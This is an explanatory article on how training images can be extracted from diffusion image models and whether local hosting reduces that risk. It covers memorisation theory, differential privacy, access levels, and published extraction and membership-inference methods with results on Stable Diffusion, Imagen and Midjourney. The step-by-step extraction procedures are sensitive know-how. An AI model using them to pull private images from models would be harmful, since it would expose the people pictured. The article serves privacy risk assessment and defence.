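# Extracting training images from diffusion models, and whether local hosting reduces the risk

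## How diffusion models make images, and what access to one means

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by starting with an image of pure noise and removing the noise a little at a time. The first widely used image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, are diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model on a large collection of existing pictures. Most of the pictures it then makes are new, but Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered near-copies of individual training photographs from finished models. Such a copy tends to raise copyright questions first if the training pictures came from the public web, but it is a leak if they came from a hospital archive, a design studio or somebody's phone.

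The owner of the training images might try to reduce the risk of extraction by hosting the model locally, which means running it on machines they control. Whether this protects the images depends on what the model retains of them and what other people can do with the model.

### Training and generation

Training starts from a clean image x. The training program picks a time step t at random, draws Gaussian noise ε (an independent random value for every pixel) and mixes the two:

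xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the picture goes from almost intact at early steps to almost gone at late ones. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used 1,000 steps in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the first paper to get high-quality pictures from the method. By the last step, less than one per cent of the image's original strength remains.

The network f receives the noised image and the time step, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared error of that estimate:

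L = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The program averages this over images, time steps and draws of noise, and keeps adjusting the network's weights to lower the average. The weights are the numbers that make up the model file.

Predicting noise sounds harmless, since the noise contains nothing of the picture. But the network has xₜ in front of it, and anyone who knows xₜ and the noise can work out the image. An estimate of the noise is therefore also an estimate of the clean picture:

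x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t)) / √aₜ

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) rewrites the true and predicted noise in this way, which shows that the loss equals the squared error between x and x̂, multiplied by aₜ/(1 − aₜ). Training a model to predict the noise therefore also trains it to restore the training images. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which the network that generates images never receives a training image as input.

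To generate a picture, the sampler (the program that runs the network over and over) begins with pure random noise and applies the same step from t = 1,000 down to t = 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ/√(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − bₜ) + sₜ · z

Here bₜ is the small amount of noise that step t adds when turning a picture into noise. Ho and colleagues increased it from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the steps. To make an image, each pass subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every pass except the last then adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by sₜ. Coarse shapes form in the early passes and fine detail in the later ones.

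*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move in newer image generators from diffusion to flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image, and to hybrids with autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoising and flow formulations describe the same gradual transport of noise into data, so there is good reason to expect findings about memorisation in diffusion models to apply to flow matching. There is much less reason to expect them to apply to the autoregressive part of a hybrid.

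### Captions, guidance and compressed images

Conditioning steers generation with an extra input such as a class label or a caption. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) use a text encoder to turn the caption into a list of vectors. They feed these into the network's inner layers through cross-attention, which weighs each vector by its relevance to each part of the picture. Because training pairs every picture with its caption, the caption can later help someone retrieve the picture from the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows some of the captions.

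Guidance adds a term at each denoising step that pushes the image towards a chosen property. In its original form the term came from a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did away with the classifier: they blanked out the label c at random during training, so that one network learned to work with and without it, and combined the two estimates when sampling:

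(1 + w) · f(xₜ, t, c) − w · f(xₜ, t)

A larger w gives pictures that fit the label better and vary less. Guidance from an outside classifier requires no change to the diffusion model, so anyone who controls the sampler, including an attacker, can add their own guidance term.

Most current systems are also latent models. An encoder first compresses the picture, diffusion runs on the compressed version, and a decoder restores it to full size in one pass. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), how well the encoder and decoder reproduce an image sets an upper limit on the quality of anything the model generates. This also limits how exact an extracted copy can be, but it offers little protection because developers design the encoder and decoder to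 reproduce images faithfully.

### What a model can give away

Memorisation is a model's retention of a particular training image closely enough that someone can produce a near-copy from the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker might attempt, from the most to the least ambitious:

- Training-data extraction recovers a near-copy of a training image without having that image to start with.
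- Reconstruction starts from part of a training image, say a portrait with half the face blacked out, and recovers the rest.
- Membership inference takes a complete image and decides whether it was in the training set.

"Near-copy" needs a measure. In the definition that Nasr and colleagues use, an image x is extractable if an efficient procedure that has the model, but not x, outputs some x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ τ. The threshold τ is a number the tester picks, and ℓ is normally the Euclidean distance scaled by the size of the image:

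ℓ(x, x̂) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / d )

The sum runs over all d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, so the distance also lies between 0 and 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by a distance of about 0.02, while the threshold for Stable Diffusion was 0.15. Another definition counts the near-duplicates of the image in the training set. For a private collection, where most pictures occur once, extracting images with low counts matters more than extracting those that occur hundreds of times.

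The measure is deliberately strict. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an entirely recognisable Obama, but the picture's distance to every training image was above 0.3, so by this definition the model had memorised nothing there. A person who never agreed to appear in generated pictures may disagree, and an owner who promised the people photographed that "nobody will recognise you" cannot rely on an extraction test to check that promise. Pixel distance also misses copies shifted sideways by a few pixels, and it can flag images that aren't copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, a threshold of 0.05 mostly caught plain blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble each other whether or not the model has copied anything.

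How serious a breach membership inference is depends on the collection. Nasr and colleagues call it mild, which is fair for a landscape, but learning that a certain person's scan was in a cancer clinic's training set reveals a diagnosis. Membership inference also has benign uses. *DIME* (2026) points out that an artist or auditor could establish whether a given picture was used to train a model without access to the developer's training pipeline.

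Extraction and membership inference are closely related. *TRAP* (2026), which concerns language models, treats them as two uses of one comparison. Membership inference applies a cut-off to a known candidate's score. Extraction searches the model's outputs, so it depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. Finding nothing may therefore only mean too few attempts. An experiment in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this for images. On a model of celebrity faces, a membership test began to work before copies appeared in the generated images, which shows that a model that produces no copies can still reveal who was in its training set.

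### Three levels of access

Query access is only the ability to send prompts and receive images. Anyone who types into the prompt box of an image website has it. The user cannot choose the random noise from which the image starts.

Sampler access also gives the user control of the denoising process. Many image editors offer a limited form of this control. The user uploads a photograph and sets a "strength" slider, which determines how much noise the program adds before denoising the image. An attacker can do the same with a suspected training image and measure how closely the output matches the original. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar level of access, that of a "grey-box" attacker, who can read the intermediate output of every denoising step but doesn't have the model's parameters.

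Weight access means having the model file, which is now common. For example, the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* lists FLUX.1 schnell, an openly licensed model with 12 billion parameters, whose compressed version runs on a graphics card with about 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with such a file can compute the training loss on any picture at any noise level, as often as they like, and can alter or retrain the model. The model's owner cannot see any of this or take the file back.

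Published papers do not always divide access this way. Nasr and colleagues recognise only a black-box attacker, who can query the model, and a white-box attacker, who has full access to it. They count control over the noise as white-box access, so an attack labelled white-box may not require the model file.

### Differential privacy

Extraction and membership tests measure what a particular attack gets out of a particular model. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the usual definition. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

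P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits how much more or less likely any outcome can become because one record was in the training set. At ε = 0, the model can learn nothing from the data. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. At ε = 10, the upper end of the range usually accepted in deep learning research, that factor is about 22,000. δ is a small allowance added to this limit, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. It is unrelated to the distance threshold in the definition of extraction, which the literature also writes as δ.

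*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) shows that the same guarantee limits membership tests, so no test can have both few false alarms and few misses. Leaving δ aside, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members can catch at most 2.7 per cent of members when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the ceiling is above 99.99 per cent. The guarantee then rules out almost nothing at that false-alarm rate, and any reassurance has to come from how real attacks perform.

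The guarantee also depends on whether a "record" means one image or all the images of one person. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, training that achieves ε = 2 for each image achieves only ε = 40 for a person who contributed 20 of them. An owner who hears that a product "uses differential privacy" should therefore ask for ε, δ and what counts as a record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, explains how to weigh such claims. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database is impossible.

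No later computation on a model trained with differential privacy can weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds equally against someone who can only submit prompts and someone who has the model file. Local hosting, by contrast, restricts who can reach the model but doesn't change what it contains.

### Whose secrets, and where the model runs

"Privacy" can mean the secrecy of the training images, or of the prompts and pictures that users give the finished model. The risk to training images comes from users who try to extract them, and the risk to prompts comes from an operator who reads the logs. Ponomareva and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a rogue user who sees a model's outputs and an untrusted service provider. A remedy for one problem often does nothing for the other. Differentially private training does not protect prompts, because they were never in the training set.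 Running a downloaded model on a laptop keeps the prompts on that laptop, but it does not protect the people whose photographs were used to train the model. The two problems overlap only if an operator keeps what users upload and trains the next model on it.

If the owner of private images is the only user of a model trained on them, outsiders have no access to the model unless they break in. If the owner serves the model to others, those users get query access and perhaps, through editing features, some sampler access, and their prompts are sent to the owner's machines. If the owner hands out the model file, every recipient gets weight access, even if each runs the model on their own device.

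The remaining arrangement is joint training, in particular federated training, where each site keeps its images and sends only model updates. This creates exposure before the model is finished. Ponomareva and colleagues list each participant's updates and the partly trained models as separate points where an adversary might look. They would protect these mainly by limiting who can see them, and they consider differential privacy most relevant to the final parameters and the outputs, which outsiders may see in normal use.

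## Estimating how much a model will memorise

The owner of a private collection needs a rough idea of the risk before paying for a training run. Models mostly generate new images because their training stops well short of minimising the training loss. A network that minimised it exactly could generate only its training images. How close a model gets to that minimum depends mainly on the number of training images, the length of training and the size of the network.

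### What a perfect denoiser would do

Take a training set of n images y₁, …, yₙ. The network receives a noised picture xₜ and has to estimate the clean one, but any of the n images could have produced that xₜ, given the right noise. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the candidates, each weighted by the probability that it was the source. For Gaussian noise the weights are

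wᵢ = exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ · yᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ))) / Σⱼ exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ · yⱼ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)))

and the best estimate is x̂ = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove an equivalent formula. An image's weight falls with its distance from xₜ, and it falls faster as the noise gets weaker, because the divisor 2(1 − aₜ) shrinks.

Three one-pixel images are enough to show the effect: black (−1), grey (0) and white (+1). Suppose the noised pixel is 0.6.

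| aₜ (1 means no noise) | Weight on black | Weight on grey | Weight on white | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 34% | 40% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | under 0.01% | 23% | 77% | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

The best estimate is a blend of all the training images under heavy noise and becomes the nearest training image as the noise falls. Real pictures have thousands of values, and the squared distance adds up over all of them, so this switch comes much earlier in denoising than it would with only a few values. For example, if two colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels differ by only 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values, and signal and noise are equally strong (aₜ = 0.5), the picture that was not the source typically gets a weight of about one in five million. Every later denoising step pulls the sample towards a single training image, and the run ends at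 that image.

A bigger collection does not change this in practice, since n would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixel values. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that fits its training examples perfectly produces only copies of them, whereas a network that classifies pictures can fit its examples perfectly and still do well on new ones.

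### Good pictures come before copies

The perfect denoiser's output jumps abruptly from one image to another at low noise, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions long before abrupt ones. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured this delay. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and generated 10,000 pictures at each of 40 points during training. They judged quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower scores are better. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses copies of any picture that has a near-duplicate in the training set.

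With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps (each step is one update of the weights from a batch of images), whatever the number of faces. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, so doubling the collection doubled the time before copying. A model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47 per cent of its output was copies at 1.62 million. With 32,768 faces, the loss on training images was still close to the loss on unseen images after 11 million steps. With fewer than roughly 330 faces (100,000 divided by 300), this network would start copying before its image quality levelled off.

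*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) offers an explanation for the linear growth. The perfect denoiser differs from a smooth one by a small local pull towards each training image. With n images, the neighbourhood of each one contributes only 1/n of the loss, so training corrects the error there at a speed proportional to 1/n. The paper proves a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, where the training time needed is at least proportional to n/σ^ν. Here σ is the noise level and ν depends on how smooth the functions are.

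They also tested what a model learns before it starts copying. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces, with no pictures in common, and started both samplers from the same noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. When memorisation began, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces became more like those in its own training set. Until then, the models had mostly learned what faces in general look like, which is what an owner of private pictures wants.

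### Whether this holds for large models

Networks of 1 to 16 million parameters are tiny by current standards. Favero and colleagues repeated the measurement with a model of about half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. Memorisation again started later with more pictures, roughly in proportion to their number. After 262,144 training steps, copies made up 1 per cent of the output for the largest set and 100 per cent for the smaller ones. They saw the same pattern in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in a diffusion model that generates text. Marion and Wu confirmed it independently with models of 3 to 201 million parameters.

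The proportionality therefore still holds, but the number of steps per image differs. Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 300 steps per image, while the half-billion-parameter model already produced some copies at 16. Part of the gap probably comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent, whereas Favero and colleagues used Adam, the usual choice in practice, which reaches both stages in far fewer steps.

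The sources disagree about whether batch size affects how many steps a model takes to memorise its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues put every image into every step and still found that larger sets took more steps to memorise, so they concluded that repetition was not the cause. Favero and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on the number of steps rather than how often each image recurs. In Marion and Wu's experiments, though, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, so copying depended on the number of passes through the collection. The question remains unsettled, so a careful owner would track both steps and passes.

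A larger network also tends to memorise sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good pictures and the time it took to produce copies, so the break-even point hardly moved. Gu and colleagues measured the largest collection for which at least 90 per cent of the output is copies. Widening their network two and a half times raised that figure from about 1,000 pictures to about 5,000. Adding layers had a much weaker effect, which eventually reversed. Larger pictures were harder to memorise. The figure was about 8,000 at 8 by 8 pixels, just over 4,000 at 16 by 16 and 1,000 at 32 by 32.

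Marion and Wu consider memorisation largely a solved problem for models trained on many millions of pictures, because reaching the point where it begins would exceed any reasonable training budget. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) offers theoretical support, finding that in a simplified kind of network, copying begins only after a training time that grows faster than any polynomial. But both claims concern the bulk of a model's output, while a data owner cares about each picture. Nasr and colleagues recovered photographs from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which both had very large training sets.

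A small sample can miss rare copying. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 pictures generated by a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. That result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a copying rate above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million generated pictures would contain about 300 copies.

### Duplicates and captions

The onset time doesn't account for some pictures being much easier to memorise than others. Repetition is the best-known reason, and most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had many duplicates in its training set. Very few copies can be enough. When Nasr and colleagues planted pictures of random noise in a training set, some that were inserted only twice reached the top of the scale for how much the model had retained.

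A model can memorise part of an image when that part repeats across otherwise different training images. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered two furnished rooms from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one with a yellow chair and one with a white couch. Online shops had pasted different artworks onto the walls of the same stock rooms, so the files all differed. The model reproduced each room from almost pure noise, while the art on the wall kept changing. In a private collection, a studio backdrop or a burst of photographs of one child could have the same effect, and a search for identical files would miss the repetition.

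Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that captions affect copying about as much as duplicates do. In their experiments, copying was common in models trained with text and often absent in models trained without it. In an extreme case, Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the share of copies in the output rose from zero to more than 65 per cent. Because the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed, the network could use them only to tell training pictures apart.

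A very specific caption probably works in the same way. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this, finding that more general captions led to less copying when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures. Captions that contain patient numbers, names or file names give each picture its own identifier.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Broken Memories* that a memorised caption changes the model's noise estimate far more than an ordinary one does. Guidance multiplies that change, so a high guidance setting pushes the sample harder towards the memorised image.

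### Typical pictures or outliers

Researchers usually assumed for years that outliers were most at risk. Once a network has learned the general pattern, the remaining error comes mostly from unusual examples, so further training mostly fits those examples. Nasr and colleagues found evidence for this in CIFAR-10, where the pictures that a membership test detected most easily all looked very unlike the rest of the collection. They also tried to extract the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen and succeeded with three, none of which had a duplicate. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion, a smaller model trained on more pictures for fewer iterations. They didn't compare these with ordinary pictures without duplicates, so the Imagen result shows that unusual pictures can leak but not that they leak more often.

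*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order. The researchers first trained models on 20,000 distinct strings of symbols from an artificial grammar in which some rules were much more common than others. They knew exactly how probable each string was, and recorded when in training it first appeared in the model's output. Strings built from common parts appeared first, and those parts showed up too often even before the model had copied any whole string.

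They then did the same with photographs of celebrities, estimating how ordinary each face was from 40 attributes such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". Ordinary faces again came first, both in a set of 10,000 photographs and in a set of 1,000. Copies reached 29 per cent of the output with the larger set and 98 per cent with the smaller one.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A good membership test compares the model's error on a picture with the error expected from a model that never trained on it. Any decent model can restore an ordinary face, so training on it changes the error little, while training on a very odd picture changes it a lot. The time to the first copy depends on what the sampler produces when nobody steers it, and it produces ordinary faces more often than odd ones. The two measures can differ widely for duplicates, which are among the easiest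 pictures to extract but were the hardest for the membership test in CIFAR-10, because an identical picture could be in the training set whether or not the tested one was.

A model is therefore more likely to reproduce ordinary pictures by accident. Unusual pictures are easier to confirm for somebody who already has a copy, and the Imagen result suggests that an attacker who knows the caption can sometimes extract them too. The newer finding does not show that a hospital patient with a rare deformity is safe.

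Variety across the whole collection appears to help. In the artificial grammar, sets with more rare strings took longer to memorise, especially when the strings varied in broad category rather than in detail. Gu and colleagues found only a slight effect when they varied the number of CIFAR-10 classes, so an owner can't count on variety for much protection.

### Better models leak more, and so do diffusion models

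Nasr and colleagues tested, at successive stages of training, how well they could identify the images used to train their CIFAR-10 models. With the test set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of other images, the share of training images it detected rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as FID, a measure of image quality, improved. They warned that stronger models in future may be even less private.

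The curve does not separate quality from training time, however, since the better models had also trained for longer. Marion and Wu's results suggest that better quality need not bring more memorisation, because adding pictures improved the best quality a model reached and also delayed memorisation. A model that is good because it trained on more pictures is likely to memorise less than one that reached the same quality by going over the same pictures more often.

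An owner might consider avoiding diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues compared two diffusion models with five generative adversarial networks (GANs), generating about a million CIFAR-10 pictures with each model.

| Model | Type | FID | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
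| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

At equal image quality, the diffusion model leaked twice as many training images as the best GAN. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, membership tests also detected more of a diffusion model's training images (50 per cent) than of the GANs' (under 30 per cent), even though the attacker on the GANs had access to a part of the network that developers don't normally release. Among the GANs, image quality and leakage were only loosely related, since DiffBigGAN made much better images than E2GAN but leaked fewer training images.

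So a GAN lowers the risk without removing it, and it may memorise many of the same pictures as a diffusion model. One GAN had memorised 361 images, of which 244 were also among the 1,280 that the researchers had extracted from their diffusion models. By chance, the overlap would be about 10. Some pictures are evidently easy for almost any generator to memorise.

### An estimate before training

The owner can start with the number of pictures in the collection (n), the planned number of training steps (T) and the number of images per batch (B). Near-duplicates should count as one picture in n, but that picture is at greater risk of being memorised. T/n is the number of steps per picture, and T × B/n is the number of passes through the collection. The half-billion-parameter model of Favero and colleagues offers a cautious comparison. At 16 steps per picture and 2,048 passes, 1 per cent of its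 output was copies.

Suppose a studio plans to train a model from scratch on 2,000 photographs, for 260,000 steps with batches of 128. That is 130 steps per photograph and more than 16,000 passes through the collection, both roughly eight times the yardstick. The studio should expect nearly everything the model produces to be a copy. To stay under the yardstick, it would have to stop before about 32,000 steps, and the model's images may not be good enough by then. A studio with a collection this size is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which carries different risks because that model can already generate images.

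An archive with a million distinct pictures is at much lower risk. Training for 500,000 steps with batches of 256 amounts to half a step per picture and 128 passes over the archive. Both figures are far below the yardstick, so wholesale copying is very unlikely. With batches of 4,096, the same number of steps would make 2,048 passes. The run would then look safe if memorisation depends on steps per picture but borderline if it depends on passes, so the disagreement over batch size starts to affect a real decision.

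Because the constant varies between set-ups, a small pilot is more useful than any published figure. The owner trains the intended model, with the intended batch size, on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and holds back another 1,000. The onset is the point where the loss on the held-back pictures stops falling while the loss on the training pictures continues to fall. If that happens at 12,000 steps, the onset is at about 12 steps per picture, and a full collection of 50,000 pictures should reach it at around 600,000 steps. The owner can check this scaling with a second pilot on 2,000 pictures, where the onset should come at about 24,000 steps.

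The forecast applies to the collection as a whole. The margin should be larger than the pilot suggests if the full training run involves specific captions, repeated backgrounds or a wider network that the pilot didn't include. Even the archive with a million pictures should assume that a few will be extractable and that membership tests will work on many more. It can't tell which ones until it has a model to test.

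## Testing a model through prompts alone

A model's owner can test it as an outsider with query access would, by sending prompts and checking the generated images for copies of training images. The best-known test of this kind is generate-and-filter. Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues used it to recover photographs from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The method requires a great deal of computing but no access to the model's internals.

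### Generate and filter

1. Choose captions. The researchers used the captions of training images with many near-duplicates, because models memorise these far more often. Comparing 160 million pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a network that summarises a picture as a list of 512 numbers, and compared the lists.
2. Generate 500 images for each caption, each from different random noise.
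3. Compare every pair of the 500. Cut each image into 16 square tiles, measure the distance between matching tiles, and keep the largest of the 16 distances.
4. Flag the caption if at least 10 of the 500 images are all close to one another.
5. Compare the flagged images with the training set.

Agreement between runs matters because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many pictures, and the starting noise normally determines which one the sampler makes. If ten different starts lead to nearly the same picture, the model has most likely tied the caption to one training image. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, measured the effect with LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look. For memorised prompts, pictures from different noise differed by only 0.04 on average. Suppressing the memorisation raised the figure to more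 than 0.6.

The test compares images tile by tile because a shared plain background can also make different images look like copies. Suppose two product photographs have the same grey background in 15 of 16 tiles and differ by 0.5 in every pixel value of the remaining tile. Their distance over the whole image is only 0.125, so a threshold of 0.15 would count them as copies. The largest distance between corresponding tiles is 0.5, so the tiled comparison counts them as different images.

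The researchers set the minimum of ten by hand to limit false alarms, but this means the test usually misses rare copying. If a caption produces a copy in 5 per cent of runs, about 25 of the 500 images will be copies and the test will almost certainly flag it. If the rate is 1 per cent, about five will be copies and the test will flag the caption only about 3 per cent of the time.

### What the test recovered

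Carlini and colleagues ran the test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images to generate 175 million images. They extracted 94 training images within the strict threshold of 0.15. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. The often-quoted total of 109 comes from an addition error in their preprint.

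By ranking the flagged pictures by how closely the copies agreed, the researchers could pick out 50 memorised images without a false alarm. When they picked enough pictures to include every memorised image among those flagged, more than half of their picks were still correct.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the search covered only duplicated images. Of the extracted images, 58 per cent had a recognisable person as the main subject, 17 per cent showed products for sale, and 14 per cent were logos or posters. The researchers expect that a model trained on medical images would leak them in the same way.

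The researchers also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, but tried only 1,000 captions to limit the computation. The table also includes their attempts to extract outlier images.

| Model | Captions tried | Images extracted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 | 0.027% (1 in 3,700) |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
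| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% (1 in 167) |

Imagen leaked training images about 85 times as often per duplicated caption as Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is misleading because the Imagen captions came from the very top of its duplication ranking, while the Stable Diffusion captions reached much further down. The published totals don't show how many of the 94 Stable Diffusion extractions came from its own top 1,000 captions, so its rate there could be anywhere from zero to 9.4 per cent, which is four times Imagen's rate.

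Comparing only the 500 most unusual images in each training set is fairer. All three images extracted from these sets came from Imagen, but that would happen about one time in eight even if both models were equally likely to leak training images. The researchers also failed to extract any of the next 9,500 unusual images from Stable Diffusion, which makes a real difference between the models more likely, but three extracted images are still weak evidence.

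None of these rates applies to a whole training set. The 94 extracted images are less than one in a million of Stable Diffusion's training images, but the researchers never tried to extract most of the others.

### The one-step test and template copies

Generating 500 finished pictures per caption takes a lot of computation. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that one denoising step is often enough to spot a memorised caption. After that step, an ordinary caption gives a blur because many pictures are still possible, whereas a memorised caption already gives clear outlines.

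Webster turned this into a noise test and an edge test. The noise test measures how much the network changes pure noise in one step:

score(c) = ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, σ its strength, and D the network's estimate of the clean picture for caption c. A high score suggests that the model may have memorized a training image for that caption. Webster calls this a white-box test, but it requires only the starting noise and the network's output, so access to the sampler is enough.

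The edge test generates four pictures from different noise, using one step for each, and counts the edges that recur in the same place. It can run through prompts alone if the service lets users set the number of steps, as Midjourney did. Each caption takes four passes through the network, compared with at least 8,000 to generate 500 finished pictures. On Stable Diffusion v1, however, Webster first used the noise test to cut 2 million captions to 30,000, so the savings there depended on more than the ability to send prompts.

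The tests that need less computation also found a kind of copying that generate-and-filter tends to miss. In what Webster calls a template verbatim, the model reproduces most of a training image while one part varies. In a typical example from Webster, only the colour of a carpet changes. The rooms that Sharma and Martiniani recovered are also template verbatims. To confirm such a copy, Webster searched the training set for the nearest image and compared the two with the varying region masked out.

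| Model | Exact copies | Copies of an image with a different caption | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster entered about 100 prompts by hand into Midjourney, a closed service, and varied the number of steps to look for copies. This produced 15 copies, which is a high yield, but the prompts were among those that had scored highest on Stable Diffusion v1, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary prompts. It does show that prompts found on an open model can work on a closed one, presumably because the two trained on many of the same web pages.

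The developers of Stable Diffusion v2 and DeepFloyd IF had removed duplicates from the training data, and Webster thinks this is why exact copies became rare. Template copies survived because pictures that differ only in the carpet are separate files. Kim and No dispute this explanation for Stable Diffusion and attribute the drop mainly to a change in how version 2.1 fills the unused space after a short prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, provides evidence that the data matters too. It reports running generate-and-filter on two models with the version 2.1 design. Removing near-duplicates as well as exact duplicates cut the number of flagged images to a fifth.

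### Finding prompts without the captions

The tests so far start from known captions. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, searched for prompts that trigger memorised images without using the training set at all. They relied on a score from *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), which compares the network's noise estimates with and without the prompt p at the first denoising step:

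D(p) = average of ‖f(x_T, T, p) − f(x_T, T, ∅)‖

The average is over different draws of the starting noise x_T, and ∅ is an empty prompt. A memorised prompt scores higher than an ordinary one 96 per cent of the time with one draw, and 99 per cent of the time with four.

The search begins with a sentence of blanks. The program uses a language model to suggest words for one blank and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(D/K), where D is the score and K sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. It then repeats this at another position. For each promising sentence, the researchers generated 100 pictures, kept any group of at least 20 similar ones, and looked for the original with a reverse image search. A person checked each match.

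The method found 151 memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1, compared with 111 in Webster's published list, and 55 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 25. Images with the same layout count as one. Finding each new image took about two hours on one high-end graphics card. The method requires the network's noise estimates, so it doesn't work on a closed service. Its reverse image search would also fail for a private collection that was never online, although the owner can compare generated images with the collection directly.

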